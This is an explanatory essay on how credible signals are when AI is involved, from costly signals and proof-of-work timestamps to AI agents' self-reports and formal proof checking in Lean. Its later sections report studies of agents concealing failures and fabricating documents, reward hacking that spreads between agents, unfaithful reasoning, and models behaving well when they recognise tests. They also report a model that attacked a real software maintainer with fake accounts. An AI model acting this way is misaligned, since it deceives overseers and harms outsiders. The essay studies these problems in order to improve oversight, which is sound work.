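AI can also make a signal more informative if it helps able people more than others. Suppose an expert and a novice both write poor English, and their pitches score 45 and 40 out of 100. If AI fixes only the language, the expert's knowledge becomes visible, and the scores might rise to 80 and 60. AI has the opposite effect when it helps the novice more. If both write fluent English and their pitches score 70 and 50, AI might improve the novice's thin content and raise the scores to 80 and 75, so an investor can barely tell them apart.

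*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors then judged the writers' expertise, which the researchers already knew. On average, access to ChatGPT made these judgements 4 to 9 percent less accurate. But judgements of writers from countries where English is not the main language became more accurate, because the experts in this group gained more from ChatGPT than the novices did. Evaluators also became more interested in costlier evidence, such as background investigations, when candidates could use AI.

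In this model, AI's effect on accuracy depends on the covariance between expertise and the boost from AI, which is positive if experts tend to get a bigger boost and negative if novices do. Zero covariance still harms accuracy, because the boost varies from person to person and adds noise. Accuracy improves only when the covariance is far from zero in either direction. For example, if AI helped novices so much that their pitches became better than the experts', evaluators who knew this could treat a polished pitch as a warning sign.

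A signal can also stay informative but cost honest people more. In the bookkeeping example, suppose AI helps only careless applicants and cuts their cost from €26,000 to €15,000. Employers can still separate the two groups by making the course 1.4 times as long, which raises the cost to €21,000 for careless applicants and from €12,000 to €16,800 for careful ones.

Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, prove a similar result for a market in which workers can buy AI output and present it as their own. If workers can't also sell the output elsewhere, as with coursework, there is an equilibrium in which employers still work out everyone's ability. Less able workers buy some or all of what they submit, so the most able have to produce more to stand out and may work harder than before AI. As AI output becomes almost free, the effort of earning recognition cancels nearly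 all the most able workers gain from it, and they end up no better off than the least able. This corresponds to the last row of the bookkeeping table, where 40 courses cost as much as the certificate is worth.

### Costs that AI does not remove

Some signals are hard to fake because a liar may face consequences later, or because faking them takes resources that a language model cannot supply. The table shows what a liar would risk or need to fake each signal, and when the signal stops being reliable.

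| Cost | What a liar loses | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A deposit | The money, if someone shows that the claim is false | Nobody can show it, or the lie is worth more than the deposit |
| A long public record | Future business that depends on the record | The liar plans to disappear after one large fraud |
| Supervised time in person | Effort that he can't hand over to a machine | A more able person attends in his place |
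| Legal liability | Fines or years in prison | The authorities can't identify or reach him |
| Computation | The price of redoing work that others have done | The puzzle is easy, or the prize is very large |

A deposit can deter lying if liars are much more likely to lose it than honest people. Suppose a roofer says he has used fire-resistant materials and leaves €10,000 with a neutral body for two years, which he loses if an inspector rejects his claim. The inspector would expose a false claim 80 percent of the time and wrongly reject an honest one 2 percent of the time, so a liar can expect to lose €8,000 and an honest roofer €200. If cheap materials save €5,000, the saving is less than the extra €7,800 a liar can expect to lose.

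If the neutral body relies instead on photographs, which the roofer can generate, it might expose only 30 percent of false claims. A liar's expected loss would then fall to €3,000, making the lie profitable. A deposit therefore needs a final check based on evidence that is hard to forge, and it adds little credibility to claims that nobody can check.

A long trading record works like a deposit, because a seller who cheats risks losing the future income it brings. If good reviews bring her an extra €15,000 a year and she plans to trade for ten more years, she would be foolish to risk them for a €5,000 fraud. AI can write a thousand reviews in an afternoon, but it cannot add ten years of dated payments to a marketplace's records. Criminals can still buy or steal an old account, and a seller who is about to retire has much less to lose.

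Time spent on an exam is useful evidence of knowledge because the exam is supervised. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite an experiment at a British university in which examiners missed 94 percent of the AI-written answers. They also report that the ACCA, an accountancy body, moved its regular exams to test centres from March 2026 wherever centres were available. Every candidate spends the same time in the test centre, but a candidate who knows the subject needs far less preparation to pass.

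Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, calculates how much supervised evidence an employer needs. His model assumes that able applicants have a larger cost advantage in a supervised work trial than in written work. Suppose being recognized as able is worth €2,000, and each day of a trial costs a weak applicant €500 in effort and an able one €200. A four-day trial would cost the weak applicant the full €2,000 he could gain, but the able one only €800, so it separates the two groups however good AI becomes at writing letters. If the employer can offer only two days, the trial costs the weak applicant €1,000, and the written work has to cost him another €1,000 to deter him. AI may make that impossible, and able and weak applicants may then submit the same letters and complete the same trials.

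Somewhat longer trials can backfire in this model. The company that sells the AI tool may respond by changing its product and prices to suit weak applicants instead of able ones, which can leave the employer knowing less than before. Nobody has yet tested this theoretical result on a real market.

Legal liability can send a liar to prison for years but poses almost no risk to someone who tells the truth. It works well for claims by people who can be found and have a career to lose, such as an accountant who signs a company's accounts.

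### Proof of work as a timestamp

Proof of work is evidence that somebody has spent a certain amount of computation. The usual puzzle is to find a number that, when hashed together with a message, gives a hash beginning with a set number of binary zeros. Trial and error is the only known practical method. Each extra zero doubles the work, so

average tries needed for k zeros = 2^k

Solving the puzzle with 40 zeros takes about 1.1 trillion tries, or 18 minutes at a billion tries a second, but checking an answer takes one try.

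Solving a puzzle takes a liar as much work as an honest person, so it doesn't show that a message is true. But requiring a puzzle for each message can limit how many are sent. If each one costs one cent to solve, someone who writes 30 emails a day pays 30 cents, while a spammer who sends ten million pays €100,000.

Used as a timestamp, the same puzzle costs a forger far more than an honest person. The digital currency Bitcoin adds a block of entries to a public chain about every ten minutes. Each block contains the hash of the one before it, as in the append-only logs described in the previous section, and also the solution to a puzzle. A photographer can put the hash of a picture into today's block for a modest fee, while other people solve the puzzles to earn bitcoin. Someone who wants to insert a hash into last year's block has to solve that block's puzzle again, and then the puzzle in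 every later block:

forgery cost = blocks since the claimed date × average tries per block × cost per try

If each block costs €100,000 to solve, an invented figure, the cost of forgery grows with the age of the entry:

| Claimed age of the entry | Blocks to redo | Forgery cost |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 6 | €600,000 |
| One day | 144 | €14.4 million |
| One year | 52,560 | €5.3 billion |

The forger also has to work faster than everyone else on the chain combined, because the chain keeps growing while he tries to catch up. Anyone can add up the work in a chain without trusting whoever supplied it, then judge whether a forger could have done that much. The difficulty of forging a land register, by contrast, is hard to estimate because it depends on how honest the clerks are.

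The result of this calculation depends on its inputs. Better chips lower the cost per try, and a flaw in the hash method could lower it much further. A chain with few miners is also cheap to rewrite.

### The patient attacker

A costly signal deters only people whose expected gain is smaller than its cost. In October 2026 thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, after months of preparation. The FBI blames a North Korean hacking group, which North Korea denies. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) carries a Reuters report on the exchange's own account of the theft, which describes these steps:

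1. In June, an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets, the systems that store and trade cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance later discovered this and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team.
2. In September, another engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed for a post at a company that did not exist and met its supposed chief executive online. The engineer then downloaded malicious code.
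3. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
4. On 29 October, they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen login details to start the theft, which lasted nearly four hours.

A job interview with a chief executive is evidence of a real vacancy because it takes effort to fake. Even without AI, a criminal could have an accomplice play the chief executive, but the interview would still take an hour of somebody's time and require a plausible company. That is too much trouble for a criminal who hopes to steal a few hundred euros from each victim.

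The operation cost little compared with the $6.3 billion the thieves took. If it cost $5 million, a generous guess, it was worth attempting at any chance of success above 1 in 1,260. Binance says it detected and stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. Even if each of those had also cost $5 million, all 58 attempts would have cost $290 million, less than a twentieth of the amount stolen.

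A patient fraudster can also defeat a signal that takes time to build. He can complete 200 small sales honestly, collect 200 genuine reviews and then cheat on one very large order. If the small sales roughly cover their own expenses, the record costs him little money. A record of €50 sales is therefore weak evidence about a €500,000 order, so buyers should compare the value of a seller's reputation with the size of the order.

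Limiting how much such attackers can steal is usually a better defence than raising the cost of the signal. No job interview could cost enough to deter someone who hopes to steal billions, but a company can limit how much money anyone can move in an hour. If each attack could take at most $2 million, an attack that cost $5 million would lose money even if it succeeded.

### Whether costly signals favour the rich

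A €5,000 deposit may separate people by wealth instead of honesty, because a rich liar can easily afford it and an honest applicant with no savings cannot. This is a serious objection to deposits, and it also applies to supervised time. A parent with two jobs may find a four-day trial harder to manage than a less able applicant with free time and family money.

Scaling the deposit to income helps, because losing €500 may hurt a poor person as much as losing €5,000 hurts a rich one. But a rich fraudster could pay a poor person to make the claim for him and risk only the smaller deposit. A charity, union or insurer could also provide the deposit. The sponsor would then have a reason to check applicants, but it might turn away those it finds hard to assess, who often have the least money.

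Signals that take little effort can also be unfair. Before AI, a good pitch favoured people who had grown up speaking English. Cowgill and colleagues' experiments suggest that AI removed some of that advantage and made it easier to recognise experts from other countries. But on Freelancer.com, the old signal took about a minute and a half of work, which nearly everyone could manage. Work histories have partly replaced it, and newcomers don't have them, as Cui and colleagues point out. In the later part of Galdin and Silbert's data, 84 percent of the workers had applied for jobs but had never been hired on the platform.

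Employers can bear the cost themselves. Galdin and Silbert suggest contracts that encourage short exploratory hiring, so that employers learn about ability from the work itself. A paid half-day task takes only the applicant's time, and it gives newcomers a first entry in their work history. An employer can't offer one to everybody, since the average job in the later data attracted 63 applications. Choosing candidates for the trial by work history would shut newcomers out again, so the employer could fill a few places by lottery.

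## What an AI system's report on its own work is worth

AI agents carry out long tasks by searching the web, running programs and editing files. People who delegate work to them often can't judge the result. The overseer, the person responsible for an agent's work, may lack the time or expertise to repeat it, so she depends on the agent's self-report, its own account of what it did and whether it succeeded. Some signals are believable because they take effort to produce, but an agent can write "done" in a moment whether or not the work is sound.

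### Several documents from one source

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair its invoicing program. The agent writes the new code, a summary of the changes, a log of its steps and a set of tests that the code passes. If it misunderstood how the company charges tax, it probably repeated the mistake in the tests, and the code passes because both contain the same wrong figure. Like the faces on a faked video call, the four items may amount to one source, in which case an overseer shouldn't multiply their likelihood ratios as if they were independent evidence.

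The value of an agent's report on its own work depends on what the agent writes after a failure. Suppose it succeeds in 80 percent of tasks and reports success after every success and half of its failures. A report of success then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.5 = 2, which raises the odds of success from 4:1 to 8:1, and the probability from 80 percent to about 89 percent. Over 1,000 tasks, the overseer would receive 900 reports of success, 100 of them false. In the other 100 reports, the agent would admit failure, and the overseer could believe all of them because this agent never reports failure after succeeding.

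| Failures reported as "done" | Likelihood ratio of "done" | Confidence if 80% of tasks succeed | Confidence if 20% of tasks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 99.5% | 93% |
| 10% | 10 | 98% | 71% |
| 50% | 2 | 89% | 33% |
| 100% | 1 | 80% | 20% |

The agent usually fails hard tasks, so its work on them can still be more likely wrong than right after it reports "done", even if it is twice as likely to report this when the work is right as when it is wrong.

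### How often agents hide a failure

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how often agents conceal failures. The study gave 200 simple tasks to agents built on 11 models. Each task had an obstacle, such as a file that would not open. Another AI model then judged whether the agent had admitted the problem. The last column of the table assumes that an agent always reports success when it succeeds.

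| Obstacle | What a dishonest agent did | Average rate | Ratio of "done" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files was broken | Answered as if it had read the file | 62.5% | 1.6 |
| The file lacked the needed information | Answered as if the file supported the answer | 76.4% | 1.3 |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file without mentioning it | 53.6% | 1.9 |
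| The download tool was missing | Carried on as if the download had worked | 72.1% | 1.4 |
| The requested document did not exist | Carried on as if it had found the document | 60.7% | 1.6 |

These ratios are all slightly worse than the 2 in the invented example. They also cover only obstacles that the agent had a chance to notice. An agent that makes a mistake without noticing will report success every time. On the other hand, all 11 models date from 2025 or earlier.

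When the requested document did not exist, agents fabricated it in 45 percent of runs on average. One task asked for a nonexistent government white paper on AI security. An agent would write the white paper, save it under the requested filename and produce a policy analysis of it. An overseer who compared the analysis with the white paper would find that they agreed, because the agent had written both. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), the full version of the study, also describes invented medical records.

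Guo and colleagues think this happens because developers train agents to give helpful, complete-looking answers, while a broken tool produces only a brief error message that an agent can ignore. The wording of the request also matters. One DeepSeek model failed to report the problem 87.5 percent of the time when the request required a specific output format and 47.5 percent when it didn't, perhaps because the format left no obvious place for a caveat. Explicit instructions about honesty cut the rate of unreported problems for another model, GLM-4.5, from 77.5 to 30 percent, which would raise the ratio of its "done" from 1.3 to 3.3. Giving an agent a dedicated function for reporting failure cut the rate from 92.5 to 25 percent when the reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5 to 87.5 percent when the download tool was missing.

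### When the work passes by cheating

An AI agent can reach a stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, for example by changing a test so that bad code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. The agent's report that all tests pass may then be true even though the code is still bad.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. The table gives results for eight of the 20 models. Some of the figures come from a TechCrunch story relayed in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI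 та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

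An agent could cheat and then admit it, so a cheating rate doesn't measure how often agents give false reports. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked whether models admit to cheating. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in hacking exercises. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some called a forbidden action acceptable, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. A model that doesn't recognise its action as cheating can answer "no" and mislead its overseer without intending to.

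Using more agents to do the same work may not help, because cheating can spread between them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the test. Cheating meant breaking their instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

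When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. A second agent could expose the first one's cheat by submitting something different. At these rates, it would do so 93 percent of the time if it worked alone, but only 6 percent of the time if it had seen the accepted cheat. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a search for copied text would not have revealed the connection between the cheats.

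Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that cheating spreads because a cheat marked "accepted" acts as permission, and because any visible cheat shows other agents a method that works.

The effect has limits. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time if they were in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39 percent, close to the 32 percent among agents that started with an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

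### What the written reasoning shows

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. An overseer who can read it may learn things the final report leaves out. Researchers test how well this works by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the hint changes the model's answer, an accurate chain of thought should mention it.

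*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which models acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25 percent of the time. It also describes a test of 12 models that anyone can download, in which 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers.

Suppose these figures are shares of the cases in which a hint had an effect, and that models never mention a hint that had none. Silence about the hint in the reasoning would then be 8 times as likely if the hint had no effect as if it had one (1 / 0.125). For silence in the final answer, the ratio would be only 1.4 (1 / 0.714). For the worst kinds of hint in the Anthropic study, the ratio would be 1.3 even for silence in the reasoning (1 / 0.75). The 87.5 percent is probably too high, because the researchers counted keywords, and a model can mention a hint without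 acknowledging that the hint decided the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models trained to reason at length are substantially more faithful than others, but that test used only one type of hint.

AISI found that when models cheated, their reasoning often did not mention it at all. Claude Opus 4.7, which sets how much reasoning it writes at each step, rarely wrote any for the cheating action. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

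A model's reasoning can also be wrong about the facts in a way that suits the task. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). The model had described its targets as simulated.

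Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated responses, so that nobody could be harmed. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into the model's notes on its earlier work, suggesting that the maintainer was a real outsider. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 generally answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run. Its answers about right and wrong therefore gave almost no evidence of what it would do. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would do harm.

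Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without the written reasoning. A plan to do something forbidden is strong evidence when it appears in that reasoning, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of good behaviour.

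### A second model as checker

An overseer with too much to read can ask another AI model to review the work. In the earlier example, the agent's "done" leaves odds of 8 to 1. If the checker approves all sound work and misses 20 percent of false reports, and its errors are independent of the agent's, its approval has a ratio of 5 and raises the odds to 40 to 1, or 98 percent. But if half of the false reports result from misconceptions the two models share, and the checker misses all of those and 20 percent of the rest, it misses 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60 percent of false reports. Its approval then has a ratio of 1.7 and raises the overseer's confidence only to 93 percent.

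AI models are likely to share misconceptions because they learn from much of the same public text, and models from one company usually have even more of their training in common. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. A common one was that a settings file for an AI coding assistant was a sign of a staged character, though many human programmers use such assistants. Three Anthropic models, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, often favoured the same bad arguments, though they made them at different rates. Shared training could explain this, but so could features of the scenario that would have misled any reader. The four AI models described in an earlier section also missed many of the same fake photographs.

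AI checkers can still be useful despite these results. Vaid's reviewer missed only 1 cheat in 172, so if it also approved all honest work, it could be as much as 172 times as likely to approve honest work as a cheat. But it read the code itself, where the cheat was visible, and it only had to find one fairly simple kind of cheating. A checker that reads only the agent's summary cannot find what the agent left out.

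A checker's "no problems found" is also a report on its own search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 records of Claude's work for cases in which the model had got into outside computer systems during tests. The search found three incidents but overlooked a set of records containing a fourth, which the company found while preparing files for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. This second search identified the same four incidents as serious and no others. Its result is better evidence because the search could be tested against a known case that the first one had missed.

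Human judgment is an imperfect standard for evaluating the checkers. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting cheating.

### Good behaviour in a test

A model's behaviour in a test seems harder to fake than its description of itself, but it predicts ordinary behaviour only if the model acts the same way when it thinks it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 5 in 1 percent and Opus 5.5 in none.

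The newer Anthropic models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised the test more often. Mythos 5 said its conduct might be under test in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from recognising the test more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

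More test runs cannot settle whether a model would misbehave in real use, because the model may recognise the tests. Suppose that half of the models that would misbehave recognise the test every time and behave well throughout. A perfect record then has a probability of 1 for a well-behaved model and at least 0.5 for a badly behaved one, so its likelihood ratio in favour of good behaviour cannot exceed 2, however many runs it covers.

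A clean result can also come from practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its main stated reason for stopping was practical difficulty, such as being unable to create an account. It might act differently if the attack were easy.

Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour, even if the model writes that its surroundings are not real. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so it might have behaved better in a real exercise. But Mythos 5 made similar statements about real people, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that a model suspected a simulation in 0.76 percent of the company's internal traffic. A model's belief that it is in a simulation therefore does little to protect real people from its bad behaviour.

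### What human supervisors can see

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology lab testing AI agents on its routine work. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged those figures across the group. The agent's final numbers fell within the permitted margin, so the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent all of them, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

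The correct number was therefore weak evidence that the method was sound. The same shortcut would have given a wrong answer for a less typical fly, and a scientist analysing new data would have had no correct answer to check it against.

A reviewer who looked at the agent's graphs could also miss a numbering error. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, it attaches every label to the wrong frame of the video. The program runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible.

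Reading everything an agent writes is rarely practical. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that answered a short question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which an overseer reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read. At 40 such questions a day, the reading would take 20 hours.

Passi and Singh also argue that reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. If an overseer carefully checks ten reports a day and one in nine is false, she finds about one error a day and stays alert. If one in 200 is false, she finds about one error every 20 working days. By then she may have stopped looking closely, and being able to pause the agent doesn't help unless she can tell when to do it.

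Passi and Singh's evidence comes mainly from one lab. They show how expert reviewers can be misled but don't report how often supervisors miss errors. The scientists caught the fly error only because they had decided to examine the method as well as the result. Many companies make an employee responsible for an agent's output without giving her the time or authority to check how the agent produced it.

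### When a good record justifies trust

Models differ too much for the results so far to justify ignoring all self-reports. The highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests was nearly 80 times the lowest. Claude Opus 5.5 reported Vaid's faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. If its true rate of staying silent were above about 3.5 percent, the chance of 84 honest reports in a row would have been less than 5 percent.

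An overseer can use such a record to match her confidence in an agent's reports to its measured error rate. If an agent succeeds in 80 percent of tasks and hides 3.5 percent of its failures, it is about 29 times as likely to report "done" after a success as after a failure, so that report raises her confidence from 80 to 99 percent. People trust accountants and builders on similar grounds. If she distrusted every report equally, she would waste effort on good agents that she could spend on bad ones.

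Checking a report is worthwhile when

chance that the report is false × loss if nobody notices > cost of the check

assuming that the check would find the error. If a check costs €30 and one report in nine is false, it pays for itself whenever an unnoticed error would cost more than €270. If one report in 200 is false, it pays only above €6,000. An overseer with a reliable agent can reasonably accept its word on a routine summary and still check a tax return.

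This is a strong argument for trusting some agents with some tasks, but a record from one task may not apply to another. In the study by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 never concealed the problem when a requested document did not exist, but concealed it 72.5 percent of the time when the download tool was missing. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, the reverse of what Vaid's own results might suggest. An overseer therefore needs a record from work that resembles hers, checked by someone other than the agent, because unverified reports of success don't show how many were true.

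To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of an agent's reports of success are false, an overseer has to check about 300 randomly chosen reports and find no false ones. At ten checks a week, building that record takes 30 weeks. A developer may replace the model before then, and the record may not apply to the new version. Gray Swan's tracker lists reports on four new models from a single week of November 2026.

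## Checks that do not depend on the AI's word

An overseer who can check an agent's work directly doesn't have to judge whether its report is honest. The strongest checks give the same result no matter who did the work. Others still require her to trust a laboratory, a chip maker, the AI's developer or a second AI model, and some claims have no practical check.

### Answers that are easy to confirm

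Some answers are hard to find but easy to confirm. Finding the two primes that multiply to 8,051 takes 23 tries if you test primes in order, but confirming the answer "83 and 97" takes one multiplication, even if the answer came from a known liar.

In October 2026 an AI system solved an old puzzle in cryptography with an answer of this kind. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves that are now widely used for digital signatures. Each curve is generated from a seed, a string of 160 binary digits. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness. The best available story, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), was that a longtime NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds by hashing a joke such as "Give Bob and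 Jerry a raise". Solinas died in 2023, and that year the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a $12,288 bounty for finding the original sentences.

There were no sentences. Anthropic's model Claude found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random-number generator, started from the time on a computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes how he confirmed this by writing his own version of the procedure:

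1. Start the generator with a particular time, such as 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.
2. Cut its output into pieces of 160 binary digits.
3. Try each piece as a seed, and reject it if the resulting curve is unsuitable.

With that starting time, the 1,842nd piece is the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. A wrong explanation would almost never produce this match. Trying every second of two years, with 10,000 pieces for each, would take about 2^39 attempts, each with a 1 in 2^160 chance of matching by luck. The likelihood ratio is therefore at least 2^121, and it doesn't depend on Claude's reliability.

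The result also makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible. In 2017 two cryptographers described how the NSA could have aimed for a rare kind of weak curve if it had about 2^70 seeds to choose from. Valsorda calculates that the NSA would have had only about 2^30, even if it could freely choose any time in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 candidates. About half of the seeds that pass the known tests never appeared in the standard, and nobody has found out why. The match also can't rule out a weakness that affects all curves of this type.

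Most work has no such convenient test. If an agent draws up a hospital's rota, a manager can quickly confirm that every shift has a nurse and that nobody works two nights in a row. She can't so easily confirm that no cheaper rota exists, because that is a claim about every possible rota.

### How a small program checks a large proof

A claim about every possible case needs a proof, which a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check takes too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians use software, most often Lean.

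The author, whether a person or an AI model, writes a statement of the theorem and a proof in Lean's language. A small program called the kernel then accepts each step of the proof only if a fixed set of logical rules allows it, however fluent the writing is. For example, if the proof has already established "if A then B" and "A", the kernel accepts "B". A reader therefore doesn't have to trust the author or read the proof, but must trust the kernel and understand the statement.

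On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He wrote it with Claude, in 17.4 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that dozens of people rebuilt the proof on their own machines within a day, and that several independently written checkers accepted it. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

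Using several checkers matters because a kernel can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, mentions that Lean has had a "soundness bug", a flaw that could let a false proof through. A bad proof is unlikely to get past several checkers written by different people, because it would have to exploit a different flaw in each. But all of them check the same statement, so if that statement isn't what its author meant, none of them will catch the mistake.

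A claim that Lean has checked a proof is just another self-report until someone else repeats the check. In July 2025 a user of Lean's public chat forum, Jon (2025), announced what he described as a complete proof about Yang–Mills theory, a famous problem in physics. Another user tried to compile it in Lean, and it failed because it referred to things that did not exist.

Repeating the check can take a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He finished the check on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. His result is slightly weaker evidence than a check on a machine Anthropic had never had access to, though there is no sign that anything was wrong with the loaned machine.

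### Whether the theorem is the right one

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a short Lean statement that looks like this theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement.

A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. For example, the kernel would accept a proof that every number that is both even and odd is a perfect square, because no such number exists. A proof can also contain a placeholder, written "sorry", that tells Lean to accept an unproved step for now. Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, point out that a project can compile while its main theorem depends on a "sorry" several files away. Software can find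 these placeholders reliably, but deciding whether a statement means the right thing is much harder.

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In 2026 OpenAI gave a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, a proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The committee withheld the material while it checked the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer could settle whether the proof was valid, so the hard question was whether it proved the announced theorem.

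The committee found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. Proving that a theory meets five conditions doesn't identify it if a different theory could also meet all five. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The committee also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it was based on, which no proof checker could have detected. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished mathematics, has about 30 expert referees grade attribution separately from correctness (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026).

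In some projects, just reading the theorem's statement takes a lot of work. Buzzard describes an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. To know what the proof establishes, somebody would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have done so carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is the system's success in proving it. That success is reasonable evidence against an accidental error that makes the theorem false, but not against one that makes it too easy to prove.

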